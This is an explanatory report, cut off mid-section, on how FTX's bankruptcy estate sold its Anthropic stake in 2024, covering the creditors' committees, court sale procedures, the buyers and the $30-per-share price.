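# The FTX creditors' committee and the 2024 sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

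## How did FTX come to own Anthropic shares, and who represented its creditors?

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas, filed for bankruptcy in the United States in November 2022, owing its customers billions of dollars. It owned a stake in Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. In 2024 the people managing the bankruptcy sold the whole stake for about $1.34 billion. Anthropic is now worth many times what it was then, and people still argue about whether FTX should have waited. Part of that argument is about how much say the Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors had. A unit of the US Justice Department appointed this panel of nine creditors to represent those with ordinary claims on FTX.

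### The stake in Anthropic

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019, and controlled both until they failed. Anthropic started at the beginning of 2021 and had about 40 staff when it announced its Series B, its second large sale of new shares to investors. The round raised $580 million, compared with $124 million for the Series A in 2021. Anthropic named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor, and Caroline Ellison of Alameda and Nishad Singh of FTX also took part.

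Most of the money for the shares came from Alameda. At Bankman-Fried's criminal trial in October 2023, Peter Easton, an accounting professor, testified for the prosecution about the bank records. He described a Slack message in which Bankman-Fried suggested wiring $500 million to Anthropic from an account of Alameda Research Ventures, the firm's investment arm, and confirmed that the payment was for that amount. Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte (2024), who contested the sale of the shares as FTX customers, attached the transcript to *Limited Objection of Sunil Kavuri, Ahmed Abd-El-Razek, Noia Capital SÀRL*. Some press accounts give $530 million, but the sworn evidence supports $500 million.

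Easton also traced the money back through a series of Alameda accounts that held FTX customers' deposits. He did not allow for any of the Anthropic money having come from elsewhere, though he did for some of Bankman-Fried's other investments. Because other funds had passed through the same accounts, he could say only that customers' money must have paid for part of those investments. For example, K5 Global, a venture capital firm, received $300 million, of which up to $127 million could have come from other sources.

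Ten days earlier, prosecutors had described the source of the money in the same way in a letter to the trial judge (U.S. Government, *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried*, 2023). They wanted to keep the jury from hearing the stake's current value. Anthropic was then seeking new money at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, and reporters had begun to suggest that the shares might help to repay customers. The prosecutors argued that a later profit on stolen money is no defence to the theft, and that venture valuations were "highly speculative": investors had valued FTX itself at around $32 billion in the year it collapsed.

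Sources disagree on the date of the investment. Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024) dates it to 2021, and The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* to October of that year, while the prosecutors put it in April 2022. The contracts probably explain the difference. Alameda Research Ventures, renamed Clifton Bay Investments, sold the shares in 2024, and its *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024) includes an attached list of the documents governing its holding. The earliest is an "M-SAFE Purchase Agreement" of 5 October 2021, which the parties amended on 4 March and again on 27 April 2022. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, is a contract under which an investor gives money to a young company and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a set price. Clifton Bay sold Series B preferred stock in 2024,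 so the SAFE presumably converted into Series B shares at some point. On this reading, Alameda made the deal in October 2021 and the investment went through in April 2022.

According to press accounts, the $500 million bought about 13.56% of Anthropic, which would value the company at roughly $3.7 billion. The crypto news site Unchained reported that by January 2024 the holding had fallen to 7.84% "on a fully diluted basis", which includes shares Anthropic might still have to issue, for instance to staff with options. The percentage fell because Anthropic had issued new shares to other investors while FTX's number of shares stayed the same. If both percentages count shares in the same way, Anthropic's total number of shares had grown by about 73%.

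A stake can shrink as a percentage without losing value. Bloomberg cited two valuations of Anthropic from around that time, $15 billion and $18.4 billion, which would make a 7.84% stake worth about $1.2 billion or $1.4 billion, well over twice what Alameda had paid. Unchained listed avoiding further dilution among FTX's reasons for selling quickly. Dilution alone is a weak reason, since new shares cost an existing holder money only if the company sells them too cheaply.

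### Chapter 11 and the people in charge

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX turned out to be about $8 billion short. On 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than 100 affiliates filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. One US company in the group, West Realm Shires, filed on 14 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

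The companies filed under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which lets a company's managers stay in control, under a court, while they settle its debts. The filing, called the petition, stops creditors from collecting on their own. The managers then gather the assets, work out who has a valid claim, and propose a plan for paying those creditors. Creditors vote on the plan, and a judge must approve it. Lawyers call companies in Chapter 11 "the debtors".

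FTX went through bankruptcy under new management. Bankman-Fried resigned in the early hours of 11 November, and John J. Ray III, a restructuring specialist who had overseen the liquidation of the energy company Enron, replaced him as chief executive. Ray (2022), in *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III*, told a congressional committee that Chapter 11 had immediately seemed to him the best way to preserve whatever value remained. His name appears under the Anthropic sale agreement, made sixteen months after his appointment.

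Three law firms acted for the debtors. FTX's *Debtors' Application for Entry of an Order Authorizing the Retention and Employment* (2022), filed in December, proposed Sullivan & Cromwell and Landis Rath & Cobb as general counsel, and Quinn Emanuel as special counsel to investigate what had happened and sue where that might recover money. Quinn Emanuel had already been advising FTX and Alameda on disputes since February 2022, and Sullivan & Cromwell had already represented Bankman-Fried in his purchase of shares in the brokerage Robinhood. Cleary (2024), in *Motion for (I) Authority to Conduct Additional Investigations*, asked to look further into the Robinhood matter. Robert Cleary was the examiner, an independent investigator whom the US Trustee appointed in 2024 after an appeals court overruled the bankruptcy judge's refusal to have one. His request raised a question about what Sullivan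 & Cromwell had known, but it was not a finding against the firm.

That judge was John Dorsey of the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware. He supervised the estate, which is everything the bankrupt companies own, held for their creditors. Under Section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code, the estate includes all the debtor's legal or equitable interests in property on the day of filing, but not property the debtor merely holds for somebody else.

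Kavuri and colleagues based their objection on that exception. They argued that FTX's terms of service left ownership of deposited assets with the customer, that Alameda had taken those assets, and that Easton had traced the money to Anthropic, so the shares were not FTX's to sell. If the court allowed a sale anyway, they wanted advance notice, a chance to bid with their claims in place of cash, and a separate account for the proceeds. The tracing evidence helped them show that FTX had spent customer deposits. It was harder to show that they owned what FTX had bought, because the accounts mixed many customers' money and the four objectors could not easily prove that the Anthropic payment came from theirs. Had the argument succeeded, the value of the shares would have gone to FTX.com customers ahead of FTX's other creditors. Dorsey allowed the sale in February 2024.

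### The official committee

Most people with money on FTX were unsecured creditors, meaning FTX owed them something and they held no collateral for it. There were far too many of them to negotiate individually. Under section 1102 of the Bankruptcy Code, the US Trustee, the Justice Department unit that monitors bankruptcies, appoints a committee to represent them, ordinarily from the largest unsecured creditors willing to serve. The US Trustee appointed FTX's committee on 15 December 2022.

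Knauth (2022), in *FTX gets official creditors committee in its bankruptcy case*, listed nine members, three of them individuals. The other six were firms or funds: GGC International, an affiliate of the crypto lender Genesis; the trading firm Wintermute Asia; Coincident Capital International; Pulsar Global; Octopus Information; and Wincent Investment Fund. According to The Block's *Committee to represent creditors formed in FTX bankruptcy case* (2022), Dorsey had put off a pending decision until a committee could give its view.

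A week after the appointment, Paul Hastings (2022) announced that it would represent the committee, with one team for the restructuring and another for financial technology. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI) relayed a report that the committee was still looking for a financial adviser. The estate pays a committee's lawyers with money that would otherwise go to the creditors.

Section 1103 lets the committee consult the debtors about how the case is run, investigate their conduct and finances, help draft the plan and advise creditors on it, and ask the court to appoint a trustee or an examiner. Section 1109 also lets it be heard in court on any issue in the case. Bloomberg Law's *Genesis Unit Among Firms Named to FTX Creditor Group* (2022) reports that such committees take part in most negotiations in large bankruptcies and that judges rely on them to help shape the payout. But section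 1103 does not let a committee run the company, sell its assets or veto a sale.

In the summer of 2023, the debtors filed a first draft of their plan. Montgomery (2023), in *FTX Creditors 'Extremely Disappointed' In Draft Ch. 11 Plan*, reported that the committee declared itself "extremely disappointed" and complained that the debtors had ignored its suggestions. The debtors replied that they had been working with the committee's advisers for months. The committee had not been able to stop the debtors from filing a draft it disliked, but it could object in public and before a judge whose approval the debtors would eventually need.

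The committee owes its duty to unsecured creditors as a group. A member who wants something different from the rest, such as a quicker payout or a bigger risk, may not use the seat to get it, and an individual customer cannot instruct the committee's lawyers. The committee owes no duty to FTX's shareholders, who receive money only if some is left after creditors are paid. Shareholders therefore have a different attitude to risk from creditors. A creditor's claim is for a fixed sum, so once the estate has enough to pay it with any interest due, further gains go to somebody else.

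### The ad hoc committee

A second group with a similar name, the ad hoc committee, also took part in the case, and reports about "FTX creditors" do not always specify which group. Its members were customers of FTX.com, the exchange for people outside the United States, who had organised themselves and hired their own lawyers. It represented the customers who had joined it, and had none of the powers in section 1103 because the US Trustee had not appointed it.

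Cleary's motion illustrates the difference in practice. He sent notice of it to both committees as separate parties, but proposed to give the unredacted text of his next report at first only to the court, the debtors, the official committee and the US Trustee. The ad hoc committee would have had to wait for the public version. Customers could also stay out of both groups and go to court on their own, as Kavuri and colleagues did over the Anthropic shares.

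### What FTX owed its customers

Customers had left dollars on the exchange as well as bitcoin, SOL and dozens of other tokens, so a plan to pay them all needed a common measure of what each was owed. US bankruptcy law generally requires the court to value each claim in dollars as of the day of the petition. In January 2024 Dorsey ruled that this requirement applied to customers' crypto.

The effect was large because FTX filed its petition near the bottom of the market. SOL, the token of the Solana network, was worth about $16 on the filing date, so a customer with 100 SOL on FTX had a claim of about $1,600, the same as a customer who had left $1,600 in cash. By the spring of 2024, SOL traded at many times that price. At ten times, buying back the 100 SOL would have cost $16,000, while the claim would still have been $1,600. Any SOL that FTX still held had also risen in value, but that gain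 belonged to the estate.

The rule is reasonable because a single date treats everyone alike, whatever they held, and lets the debtors work out what they owe without recalculating every time the market moves. But customers who had deposited coins and wanted coins back could fairly object that the rule in effect made them sell when prices were very low.

The ruling also determined what "full" repayment meant in later statements about FTX's creditors. Hodlnaut's *Seventeenth Circular* (2024), written by the failed Singapore crypto lender's liquidators for its own creditors, said that under FTX's amended plan the vast majority of unsecured creditors would make a full recovery, in cash, with interest. For the customer with 100 SOL, that meant $1,600 plus interest.

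## What say did the committee have over when and how the shares were sold?

The committee could argue before the judge for or against a sale, but the debtors decided whether to sell. Whether the committee had any further say depends on the sale procedures for the Anthropic shares, which Judge Dorsey approved in a February 2024 order (docket item 8215). Neither press coverage nor the contract for the first sale shows whether those procedures required FTX to consult the committee or get its consent.

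### The test for a sale

Under section 363(b) of the Bankruptcy Code, a company in Chapter 11 needs the court's permission to sell property outside the ordinary course of its business. It must first give creditors notice and a chance for a hearing. FTX's ordinary business had been running an exchange, so it needed permission to sell a large block of shares in an AI company.

Courts apply a "business judgment" test to such a sale. The debtors must give a sound business reason, and the judge normally defers to them if they have acted in good faith and on proper information, even if he would not have made the same sale. He also considers whether creditors had enough notice, whether the price is fair and whether the buyer is honest.

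Under this test, a committee has a weak objection if it argues only that the shares will be worth far more in three years, because competent people can disagree about when to sell a stake in a start-up, and the law leaves that choice to the debtors. It would have a stronger objection if it could show that the sale process was flawed, for example because the buyer had ties to management or rival bidders had too little time.

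Section 363(b) governs sales, so the debtors did not need anyone's permission to keep holding the Anthropic shares. If the committee had wanted an earlier sale, it would have had no motion to oppose. It would have had to press the debtors privately or ask the court for a drastic remedy, such as replacing management with a trustee.

### Small investments, and a sale that stopped

Filing a full motion for every sale is slow and expensive, so courts sometimes approve rules for future sales in advance. The *Guidelines for Asset Sales* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York recommend this to debtors who expect to make several sales over time, and suggest simplified notice for assets of little value. They do not bind the Delaware court, but FTX took the same approach there.

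Dorsey signed an order covering sales of FTX's small investments on 13 February 2023. According to The Block's *Court approves sale of certain FTX investments, tokens and equity shares* (2023), an investment qualified if FTX had put in no more than $5 million and was selling it for no more than $1 million. For stakes in investment funds, both limits were $1 million. If the company or fund did not object within five days, FTX could complete the sale without returning to court. The Anthropic stake had cost $500 million, a hundred times the limit, so FTX would need separate permission to sell it.

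FTX was already looking for a buyer in the first half of 2023, through the investment bank Perella Weinberg. Handagama (2024) reported in *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of Shareholders* that potential bidders spent months examining the investment and that the process stopped in June. She does not give a reason or mention the committee. FTX did not need a court order to offer the shares or withdraw them, so the debtors could make this first decision about timing without a hearing where the committee might have spoken.

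### The motion of February 2024

On Friday 2 February 2024 (3 February in some reports), FTX asked Dorsey to approve sale procedures for the Anthropic shares alone. The procedures allowed either an auction or a private sale. FTX also wanted to be able to sell the shares in parts, "at different times, and by different means", according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*.

FTX wanted to time its sales to Anthropic's fundraising. When a sought-after start-up raises money, investors may want to put in more than it will accept, and some will buy from an existing shareholder instead. According to Techopedia's *FTX Plans to Sell $1.4B Stake in AI Startup Anthropic*, FTX said that flexible timing would let it "capture excess demand" from Anthropic's financing rounds.

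FTX argued that it could face "stringent time constraints" when demand was high, which would make it impractical to file a separate motion, with its own notice period, for each sale. It added that shares in young AI companies can be volatile, and that the value of its Anthropic shares had changed significantly since the bankruptcy began. These were good reasons to want the ability to sell quickly, but they did not necessarily favor an early sale, since a volatile price can rise as well as fall. FTX could have obtained the procedures and then waited for years to use them.

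The motion set no date for the sale. If approved, it would let the debtors choose what FTX called the "most optimal and appropriate time", subject to a shorter court process once they had found a buyer. A committee that wanted a minimum holding period, or a say in when FTX went to market, had good reason to ask for it in February, before the judge approved the procedures.

FTX filed a second motion to shorten the notice period so that Dorsey could hear the matter on 22 February, with objections due on the 15th. Federal bankruptcy rules ordinarily require 21 days' notice of a sale like this, and FTX was giving 20. But anyone who wanted to object had only 13 days to do so in writing, which was workable for a committee with lawyers already on the case and much harder for a customer who first had to find a lawyer.

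### The hidden reference price

FTX's lawyers blacked out the motion's reference price for the shares in the public copy. The Block described it as the price they were seeking. The lawyers argued that publishing it could be "detrimental to the Debtors' goal of obtaining higher and better offers". A buyer prepared to pay $1.5 billion for the stake, for example, would probably offer less after learning that FTX would accept $1 billion.

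The secrecy also meant that ordinary creditors could not tell whether FTX had set its benchmark too low. FTX was more open about another asset it was asking to sell at about the same time, a $175 million claim against the bankrupt crypto firm Genesis Global Capital. It proposed a public minimum price for that claim of at least 95% of the highest price that leading market-makers had quoted for such claims within three days of the sale. Because dealers quoted prices for Genesis claims, FTX could publish a formula without revealing its own valuation. A stake in a private company is harder to price this way.

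The reference price may have been a strict minimum, or a threshold below which FTX had to take some further step, such as consulting creditors. The committee may have known the price despite the redaction, since debtors can share confidential figures with a committee's advisers.

### The customers who claimed the shares

The opposition that reporters described at the hearing on 22 February came from a group of customers, represented by the lawyer David Adler. They objected over ownership, not timing or price. According to Reuters' *Crypto exchange FTX to sell shares in AI startup Anthropic* (2024), they argued, as Kavuri and colleagues had in writing, that the shares did not belong to FTX because customers' deposits had paid for them.

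According to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*, FTX lawyer Andrew Dietderich replied that whatever right Adler's clients had to the proceeds of the Anthropic shares, they had the same right to the proceeds of any other asset the debtors were selling. He said all the money was going into "blended unsegregated accounts", and that FTX had $6.4 billion in cash, enough to repay any group of customers who could later convince a court that the shares had been theirs.

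The first part of this reply is questionable, because accounting evidence from Bankman-Fried's trial tied customers' deposits more clearly to Anthropic than to some of FTX's other investments. Dietderich's argument about the cash was stronger. Someone claiming particular property usually has to identify it, and mixing the proceeds with other money makes that harder. This mattered less because FTX held more than four times the shares' likely price in cash and said it could pay a successful claim. Still, the separate account that Kavuri and colleagues wanted would have protected them if FTX had spent or distributed its cash before a court ruled.

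The two sides settled the matter in court. FTX's lawyers added language to the proposed order that preserved the customers' right to argue later that they owned the money from the sale, and the customers let the sale go ahead. Dorsey called the revised order "appropriate".

The customers kept a possible claim to cash but gave up the chance of recovering the shares. The order allowed FTX to sell the shares "free and clear" of other people's claims, so a customer could not later demand them from a buyer. The sale price would also limit what the customers could win. If the shares later rose in value, the buyers would keep the gain, even if a court decided that the customers had been the rightful owners.

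### Notice, consultation and consent

Dorsey's order took effect when it was entered on the docket on 29 February, a week after the hearing. FTX signed its first sale under the procedures on 22 March. The contract between the seller, Clifton Bay Investments, and the buyers shows much of how the procedures worked. Each buyer filled in a questionnaire, and the seller's board or other governing body approved the deal as in the best interests of the estate. FTX then had two business days to file a notice of the sale with the court. It could not complete the sale until Dorsey issued a further order, based on a standard form attached to the February order.

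FTX could keep looking for better offers until the judge signed that further order. If a new buyer offered more per share, FTX could make room by cutting the allocations of the lowest-paying buyers, after giving them a chance to raise their price. It could also abandon the deal if its board decided that going ahead might breach its duties.

FTX filed the notice on the day it signed the contract. Creditors had ten days to object, as the deadline was 1 April according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. This gave the committee a second chance to go to court, now with a price and a list of buyers to examine. But the debtors had already chosen when to sell and to whom, and the judge would review their choice under the same deferential test.

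A committee can have one of three levels of say in a decision like this. A right to notice means it learns of a proposed sale in time to object. A consultation right means the debtors must also hear its views before they decide, though they may ignore them. A consent right means the debtors cannot sell without its agreement, unless the terms let them ask the judge to overrule it.

In other matters in FTX's bankruptcy, the committee sometimes had a consulting role and sometimes a right of consent. The *Order approving cooperation agreement* concerned dealings between the debtors and FTX Digital Markets, the group's Bahamian company, which had its own insolvency case in the Bahamas. It required the debtors to use their "best efforts to consult with the Committee" about any proposed agreement between the two. The committee could comment on a deal, but that clause gave it no power to stop one.

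The rules for selling FTX's cryptocurrency in 2023 were stricter. CryptoSlate reported that FTX could sell $50 million a week at first. It could later raise the limit to $100 million, one week at a time, but only with written approval from "involved parties". A permanent increase to $200 million would need another court order. FTX also had to give ten business days' notice before selling bitcoin and certain other tokens, and some parties could object.

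Neither example establishes the terms for the Anthropic shares, which were a different kind of asset and had their own order. The March contract made completion depend on the filing of the sale notice, the judge's order and the two sides keeping their promises to each other. The committee's approval was not a separate condition. This is some evidence against a veto, but it is not conclusive, because the sale also had to comply with the procedures, which could have required the committee's consent. The contract doesn't show whether FTX had to consult the committee, since the buyers had no particular reason to include such a duty in it.

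The official committee could consult the debtors and speak in court regardless of what the procedures contained. Official committees, like creditors, also receive notice of sales outside the ordinary course. The ad hoc committee's members could object to a sale as creditors. Either group would have a stronger right, such as a say over timing, price, the choice of bidder or the method of sale, only if the procedures or a private agreement with FTX gave it one.

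### What the committee did

Press accounts of the February motion, the hearing and the March notice contain no statement by the official committee for or against selling the shares. Reuters and The Block describe the customers' opposition at the hearing but do not mention the committee's position.

The committee's silence in 2024 has several possible explanations. The committee may have agreed with the sale, or obtained changes in private before FTX filed the motion, as committees often do to settle differences with debtors. Its members may have disagreed among themselves. Or it may have disliked the timing but expected to lose in court. The committee had publicly criticised the debtors over their draft plan in 2023, so its silence in 2024 perhaps makes a serious quarrel over the shares less likely, but it does not show that the committee supported selling them at that time.

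The advisers' bills may contain better evidence. Lawyers and financial advisers must apply to the court to be paid by a bankrupt estate, normally with dated entries describing what they did and for how long. Entries about Anthropic could show whether the committee's advisers reviewed the procedures before FTX filed them, discussed the reference price or examined the bids. An entry for a phone call with FTX's lawyers would be evidence of consultation, but not of what the committee recommended.

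The committee's lawyers and advisers had charged $81 million by the end of May 2024, according to The Block's *FTX lawyers and advisors charged over $500 million in bankruptcy process* (2024). That total covers about a year and a half of work on the whole bankruptcy, so it cannot be used to work out how much of the work concerned Anthropic or what advice the committee received. Still, with bills of that size, it would be surprising if the lawyers and advisers had paid no attention to a stake worth more than $1 billion.

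In October 2024, after the court approved FTX's plan for paying its creditors, the committee's lawyers, Paul Hastings (2024), announced the result. The firm highlighted the "watershed Plan Settlements" and the percentages that creditors would recover. Those settlements concerned how to divide the estate's money, so they are not evidence that the committee influenced the sale of the shares.

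## Who bought the shares, and at what price?

FTX sold its Anthropic shares in two batches in the first half of 2024, to roughly 40 buyers who all paid about $30 a share. Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, bought 37% of them. The price matched that of Anthropic's latest funding round, though FTX might have been able to get more.

### The March sale

Clifton Bay Investments, the FTX company that held the shares, signed an agreement with 24 buyers on 22 March 2024. It sold them 29,465,891 shares, about two-thirds of FTX's holding, at $30.0045 each, for a total of $884,109,327.

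| Buyer | Shares | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment Company (Mubadala) | 16,664,167 | $500.0 million |
| Jane Street Global Trading | 3,332,833 | $100.0 million |
| Fidelity funds | 1,499,775 | $45.0 million |
| Two funds run by Forge | 1,026,013 | $30.8 million |
| HOF Capital AF Growth | 999,850 | $30.0 million |
| GA-IP Opportunities II (Golden Arc and Iron Pine) | 833,208 | $25.0 million |
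| Craig Falls, an individual | 666,667 | $20.0 million |
| 16 others | 4,443,378 | $133.3 million |

The March agreement let buyers taking at least half of the shares act for all the buyers. Mubadala took 57%, so it alone could have agreed with FTX to cancel the whole sale.

The smaller buyers included three philanthropic organisations: the Ford Foundation ($5 million), Omidyar Network ($1.5 million) and the Nathan Cummings Foundation ($1 million). Many of the others were single-purpose funds, which pool money from several investors to buy shares in one company. Examples include Anthropic Pine Road LLC and Hiive Anthropic Series I. The list of buyers includes each fund's name and sometimes the firm behind it, but not the fund's investors.

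About two-thirds of the purchases come to almost exactly a round number of dollars. Mubadala paid about one dollar less than $500 million, and Jane Street $12 less than $100 million. These buyers probably told FTX how much they wanted to invest, and FTX worked out the number of shares from a price it had already fixed. The agreement allowed a different price for each buyer, but all 24 paid the same price per share. This looks more like a share offering at a set price than an auction.

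The buyers accepted the shares "as is", with no promises from FTX about Anthropic's business. They acknowledged that FTX might have confidential information about the company that it had not shared, and gave up any right to cancel the purchase or sue over such information. Terms like these suit a bankrupt seller, which wants to pay out the money without the risk that a buyer will ask for it back.

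Each buyer was to pay two business days after the judge's final order and the other conditions were in place. Either side could usually cancel a purchase that had not gone through by 20 July. Buyers could ask the judge to find that they had acted in good faith. Under section 363(m) of the Bankruptcy Code, a successful appeal does not undo a sale to such a buyer unless a court paused the sale during the appeal. Press coverage includes no mention of an objection by the 1 April deadline and no date for the final order or the payments, but the size of the second sale is good evidence that the March sale went through in full.

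### Who was allowed to buy

Anthropic could refuse a buyer. The documents due when a sale closed included its consent to the transfer and an agreement between FTX, the buyer and Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, which cites CNBC, Anthropic's founders had the right to reject investors but had no part in running the sale.

CNBC, citing anonymous sources, reported on 22 March, the day FTX filed the sale notice, that Anthropic had ruled out money from Saudi Arabia. The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out* relays the story, including one source's statement that Anthropic executives had cited national security. A later article in The Block attributes the decision to FTX, apparently by mistake. Anthropic had not ruled out other state investors, and the report carried by cryptonewz (2024) named Mubadala as one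 that could still take part.

Excluding Saudi bidders may have lowered the price, but any loss to FTX's creditors is speculative because there is no report of a Saudi offer above $30 a share. Saudi Arabia's state funds could easily have afforded the whole stake, and their interest might have given FTX more leverage with Mubadala.

Anthropic's position on Gulf money later softened. In September 2025 it named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern state funds as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. Mubadala was already a shareholder, but it had paid its $500 million to FTX, not to Anthropic.

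According to cryptonewz, the shares carried no voting rights. If so, Mubadala's purchase gave it a financial interest in Anthropic but no vote on how to run it, which may have made a foreign government's fund easier to accept as a buyer. But the sale agreement required every buyer to join a voting agreement that Anthropic's investors had updated on 30 January 2024. Such agreements often commit shareholders to vote a certain way on a few matters, such as a sale of the company, so the shares may have had limited votes that the holder could not use freely.

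The law and the contract also kept out ordinary FTX customers. Each buyer had to be a "qualified purchaser", which for an individual generally means owning at least $5 million in investments. A customer who wanted to stay invested in Anthropic could not simply take shares in place of cash. Kavuri and colleagues had asked for a chance to bid with their claims, but most customers would not have qualified even if the court had agreed.

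Buyers got the shares free of other people's claims but still subject to Anthropic's restrictions on resale. They had to join an agreement on rights of first refusal, which typically let a company or its existing investors buy shares before an outsider can. The *Anthropic Report* (2024) from Notice.co, which tracks the prices of private companies' shares, stated that Anthropic did not allow direct transfers at all, and that investors could get in only through special funds or contracts for future delivery. FTX was therefore offering a rare chance to become a direct shareholder in Anthropic, but its buyers could not count on being able to resell before Anthropic listed on a stock exchange.

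These restrictions later caused trouble for other investors. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declared any transfer of its shares, or of an interest in them, void without its board's approval. Anthropic's warning named eight trading platforms, including Hiive and Forge, whose funds had bought shares from FTX. The FTX sale agreement provided for Anthropic's consent, so the warning does not mean that those 2024 purchases were invalid. It could matter to someone who later bought a stake in one of those funds from an earlier investor.

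### The second sale

Reports that FTX had sold the rest of its shares appeared around 1 June 2024. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in 450 million sale* reported that 15 million shares sold at $30 each, for a total of more than $452 million. The biggest buyer was G Squared, a venture capital firm, which bought 4.5 million shares for about $135 million. cryptonewz's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* reported 20 other buyers, most of them venture funds. One of Forge's funds, FG-BLU, bought shares in both sales.

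The share counts rule out a third sale of any size. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, gives FTX's original holding as 44,539,240 shares in its 2026 article *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history"). Subtracting the March sale leaves 15,073,349 shares, which at $30.0045 each would bring in $452.3 million, matching the reported proceeds. If even the Ford Foundation had dropped out in March and FTX had sold those shares later, the second sale would have brought in about $457 million.

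The total number of shares also fits what Alameda paid. Notice.co lists the price of Anthropic's Series B shares as $11.2261, and 44,539,240 shares at that price would cost almost exactly $500 million. FTX sold them for about 2.7 times as much roughly two years after the investment.

### Was $30 a fair price in 2024?

FTX's whole holding brought in $1.336 billion, at $30.0045 a share. If the holding was 7.84% of Anthropic, as Handagama reported from FTX's motion, the price valued the company at about $17 billion. Blockworks had reported a valuation of around $18 billion, based on Anthropic's attempt to raise $750 million in December 2023, so FTX seems to have sold at a discount of about 5%.

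FTX probably didn't sell its shares at a discount. Notice.co lists $30.0045 as the price of most shares in Anthropic's Series D, its 2023–24 funding round, and FTX's price was the same to the hundredth of a cent. FTX and its buyers almost certainly took their price from that round. Some Series D shares sold for only $27.0041, so FTX received more per share than Anthropic did from some of its investors.

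The gap comes from counting shares differently. A private company's valuation is normally the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares, so it rises when the company issues more shares, even if the price stays the same. For example, *Anthropic stock*, a page of funding data from the trading platform Forge, lists Series D shares at $30 in both October 2023 and March 2024, but lists Anthropic's valuation as $14.55 billion in October and $18.4 billion in March.

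At $30 a share, a valuation of $18.4 billion implies about 613 million shares, but FTX's stated stake of 7.84% implies only about 568 million. If Anthropic issued the other 45 million after FTX calculated its percentage, FTX's stake had shrunk to about 7.3% by the time of the sale, and $1.336 billion was consistent with the valuation. The two sources may also have counted staff options differently. Either way, the price per share is a better guide than the percentage.

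FTX sold the shares at a premium of about 14% to the lower valuation of $15 billion, which Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* attributed to The New York Times.

FTX's shares were also worth slightly less than the ones Anthropic was selling. Forge lists a liquidation preference for Series D shares, which means that if Anthropic were wound up or sold cheaply, their holders could claim back the original price of $30 a share before ordinary shareholders got anything. Older shares usually carry the same right, but only for their own original price, which was about $11 for Series B. An investor who thought Anthropic might fail should have paid a little less for FTX's shares than for new ones, but FTX got the full price.

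Grigera Naón (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* that the buyers had "snapped up shares at firesale prices". The price looks that low only with hindsight. In a fire sale, the seller accepts less than the going rate because it needs the money at once, but FTX accepted the same price that Anthropic had charged most of its own new investors.

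It is harder to tell whether FTX could have got more than the going rate. In March it held back a third of its shares, either because it had run out of suitable buyers at $30 or because it hoped for a better price later, which it didn't get. The second sale showed that investors would still pay $30 for another 15 million shares about ten weeks later, but because FTX set a fixed price, the sale didn't show whether they would have paid more.

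Some evidence suggests that the market price had risen by then. Notice.co estimated that Anthropic's share price rose from $29.72 in the first quarter of 2024 to $36.98 in the second. If FTX could have sold its last 15 million shares at the higher price, it would have received about $105 million more. But Notice.co calculates its prices with an algorithm, from trading that mostly involved indirect interests in Anthropic. Buyers may not pay the same price for a $450 million block as for a small interest. The second quarter also ran until the end of June, after the sale, so the higher estimate may partly reflect later trading.

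Fidelity's funds, which had to publish a value for their holdings, still valued Anthropic's shares at an average of $30.15 in the third quarter. This only modestly supports FTX's price, because funds often barely change their valuation of a private company until its next funding round. FTX may also have kept to $30 because Anthropic had not yet set a new price.

### How much did Jane Street buy?

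In the same article, Grigera Naón mistakenly wrote that Jane Street spent $1.34 billion on FTX's Anthropic shares, which was the total from all the buyers in both sales. Jane Street, a trading firm where Bankman-Fried had worked for three years after university, paid $99,999,988 in March 2024, according to the list of buyers in the sale agreement. Blockworks correctly reported the amount at the time as nearly $100 million.

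Jane Street could have been one of the smaller buyers in the second sale, but the figure would still be too high. G Squared was the largest buyer in that sale, at about $135 million, so Jane Street cannot have spent more than about $235 million across both sales.

The $35 billion in the headline has the same problem. Huxiu estimated that all 44.5 million shares would be worth more than $30 billion at the price range for Anthropic's stock market listing, but Jane Street bought only 7.5% of them in March. Jane Street later invested in Anthropic's funding rounds of March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026, according to Forge, but those shares had never belonged to FTX.

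## Should the shares have been kept?

The shares that FTX sold for $1.34 billion would have been worth about $43 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026. Hardly anyone could have expected that in early 2024, and FTX's creditors would probably have received only a small part of the gain, so selling was a reasonable choice for them. A better criticism is that FTX sold every share, when it could have kept some or offered them to creditors willing to wait.

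### The case for selling in early 2024

When FTX asked for permission to sell the shares, its customers had been waiting almost 15 months for their money. At a hearing a few days earlier, its lawyers had said they expected to repay customers in full, but called this an objective and not a guarantee. FTX had $6.4 billion in cash, while prosecutors put the losses of its customers and investors at more than $11 billion.

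Fortune (2024) reported in late March that creditors "might be made whole" because John J. Ray III had helped to recover about $7 billion in assets and cryptocurrency prices had risen. Those prices could easily have fallen again. The Anthropic shares were worth about a fifth as much as FTX's cash, so a collapse in their value could have been enough to prevent full repayment.

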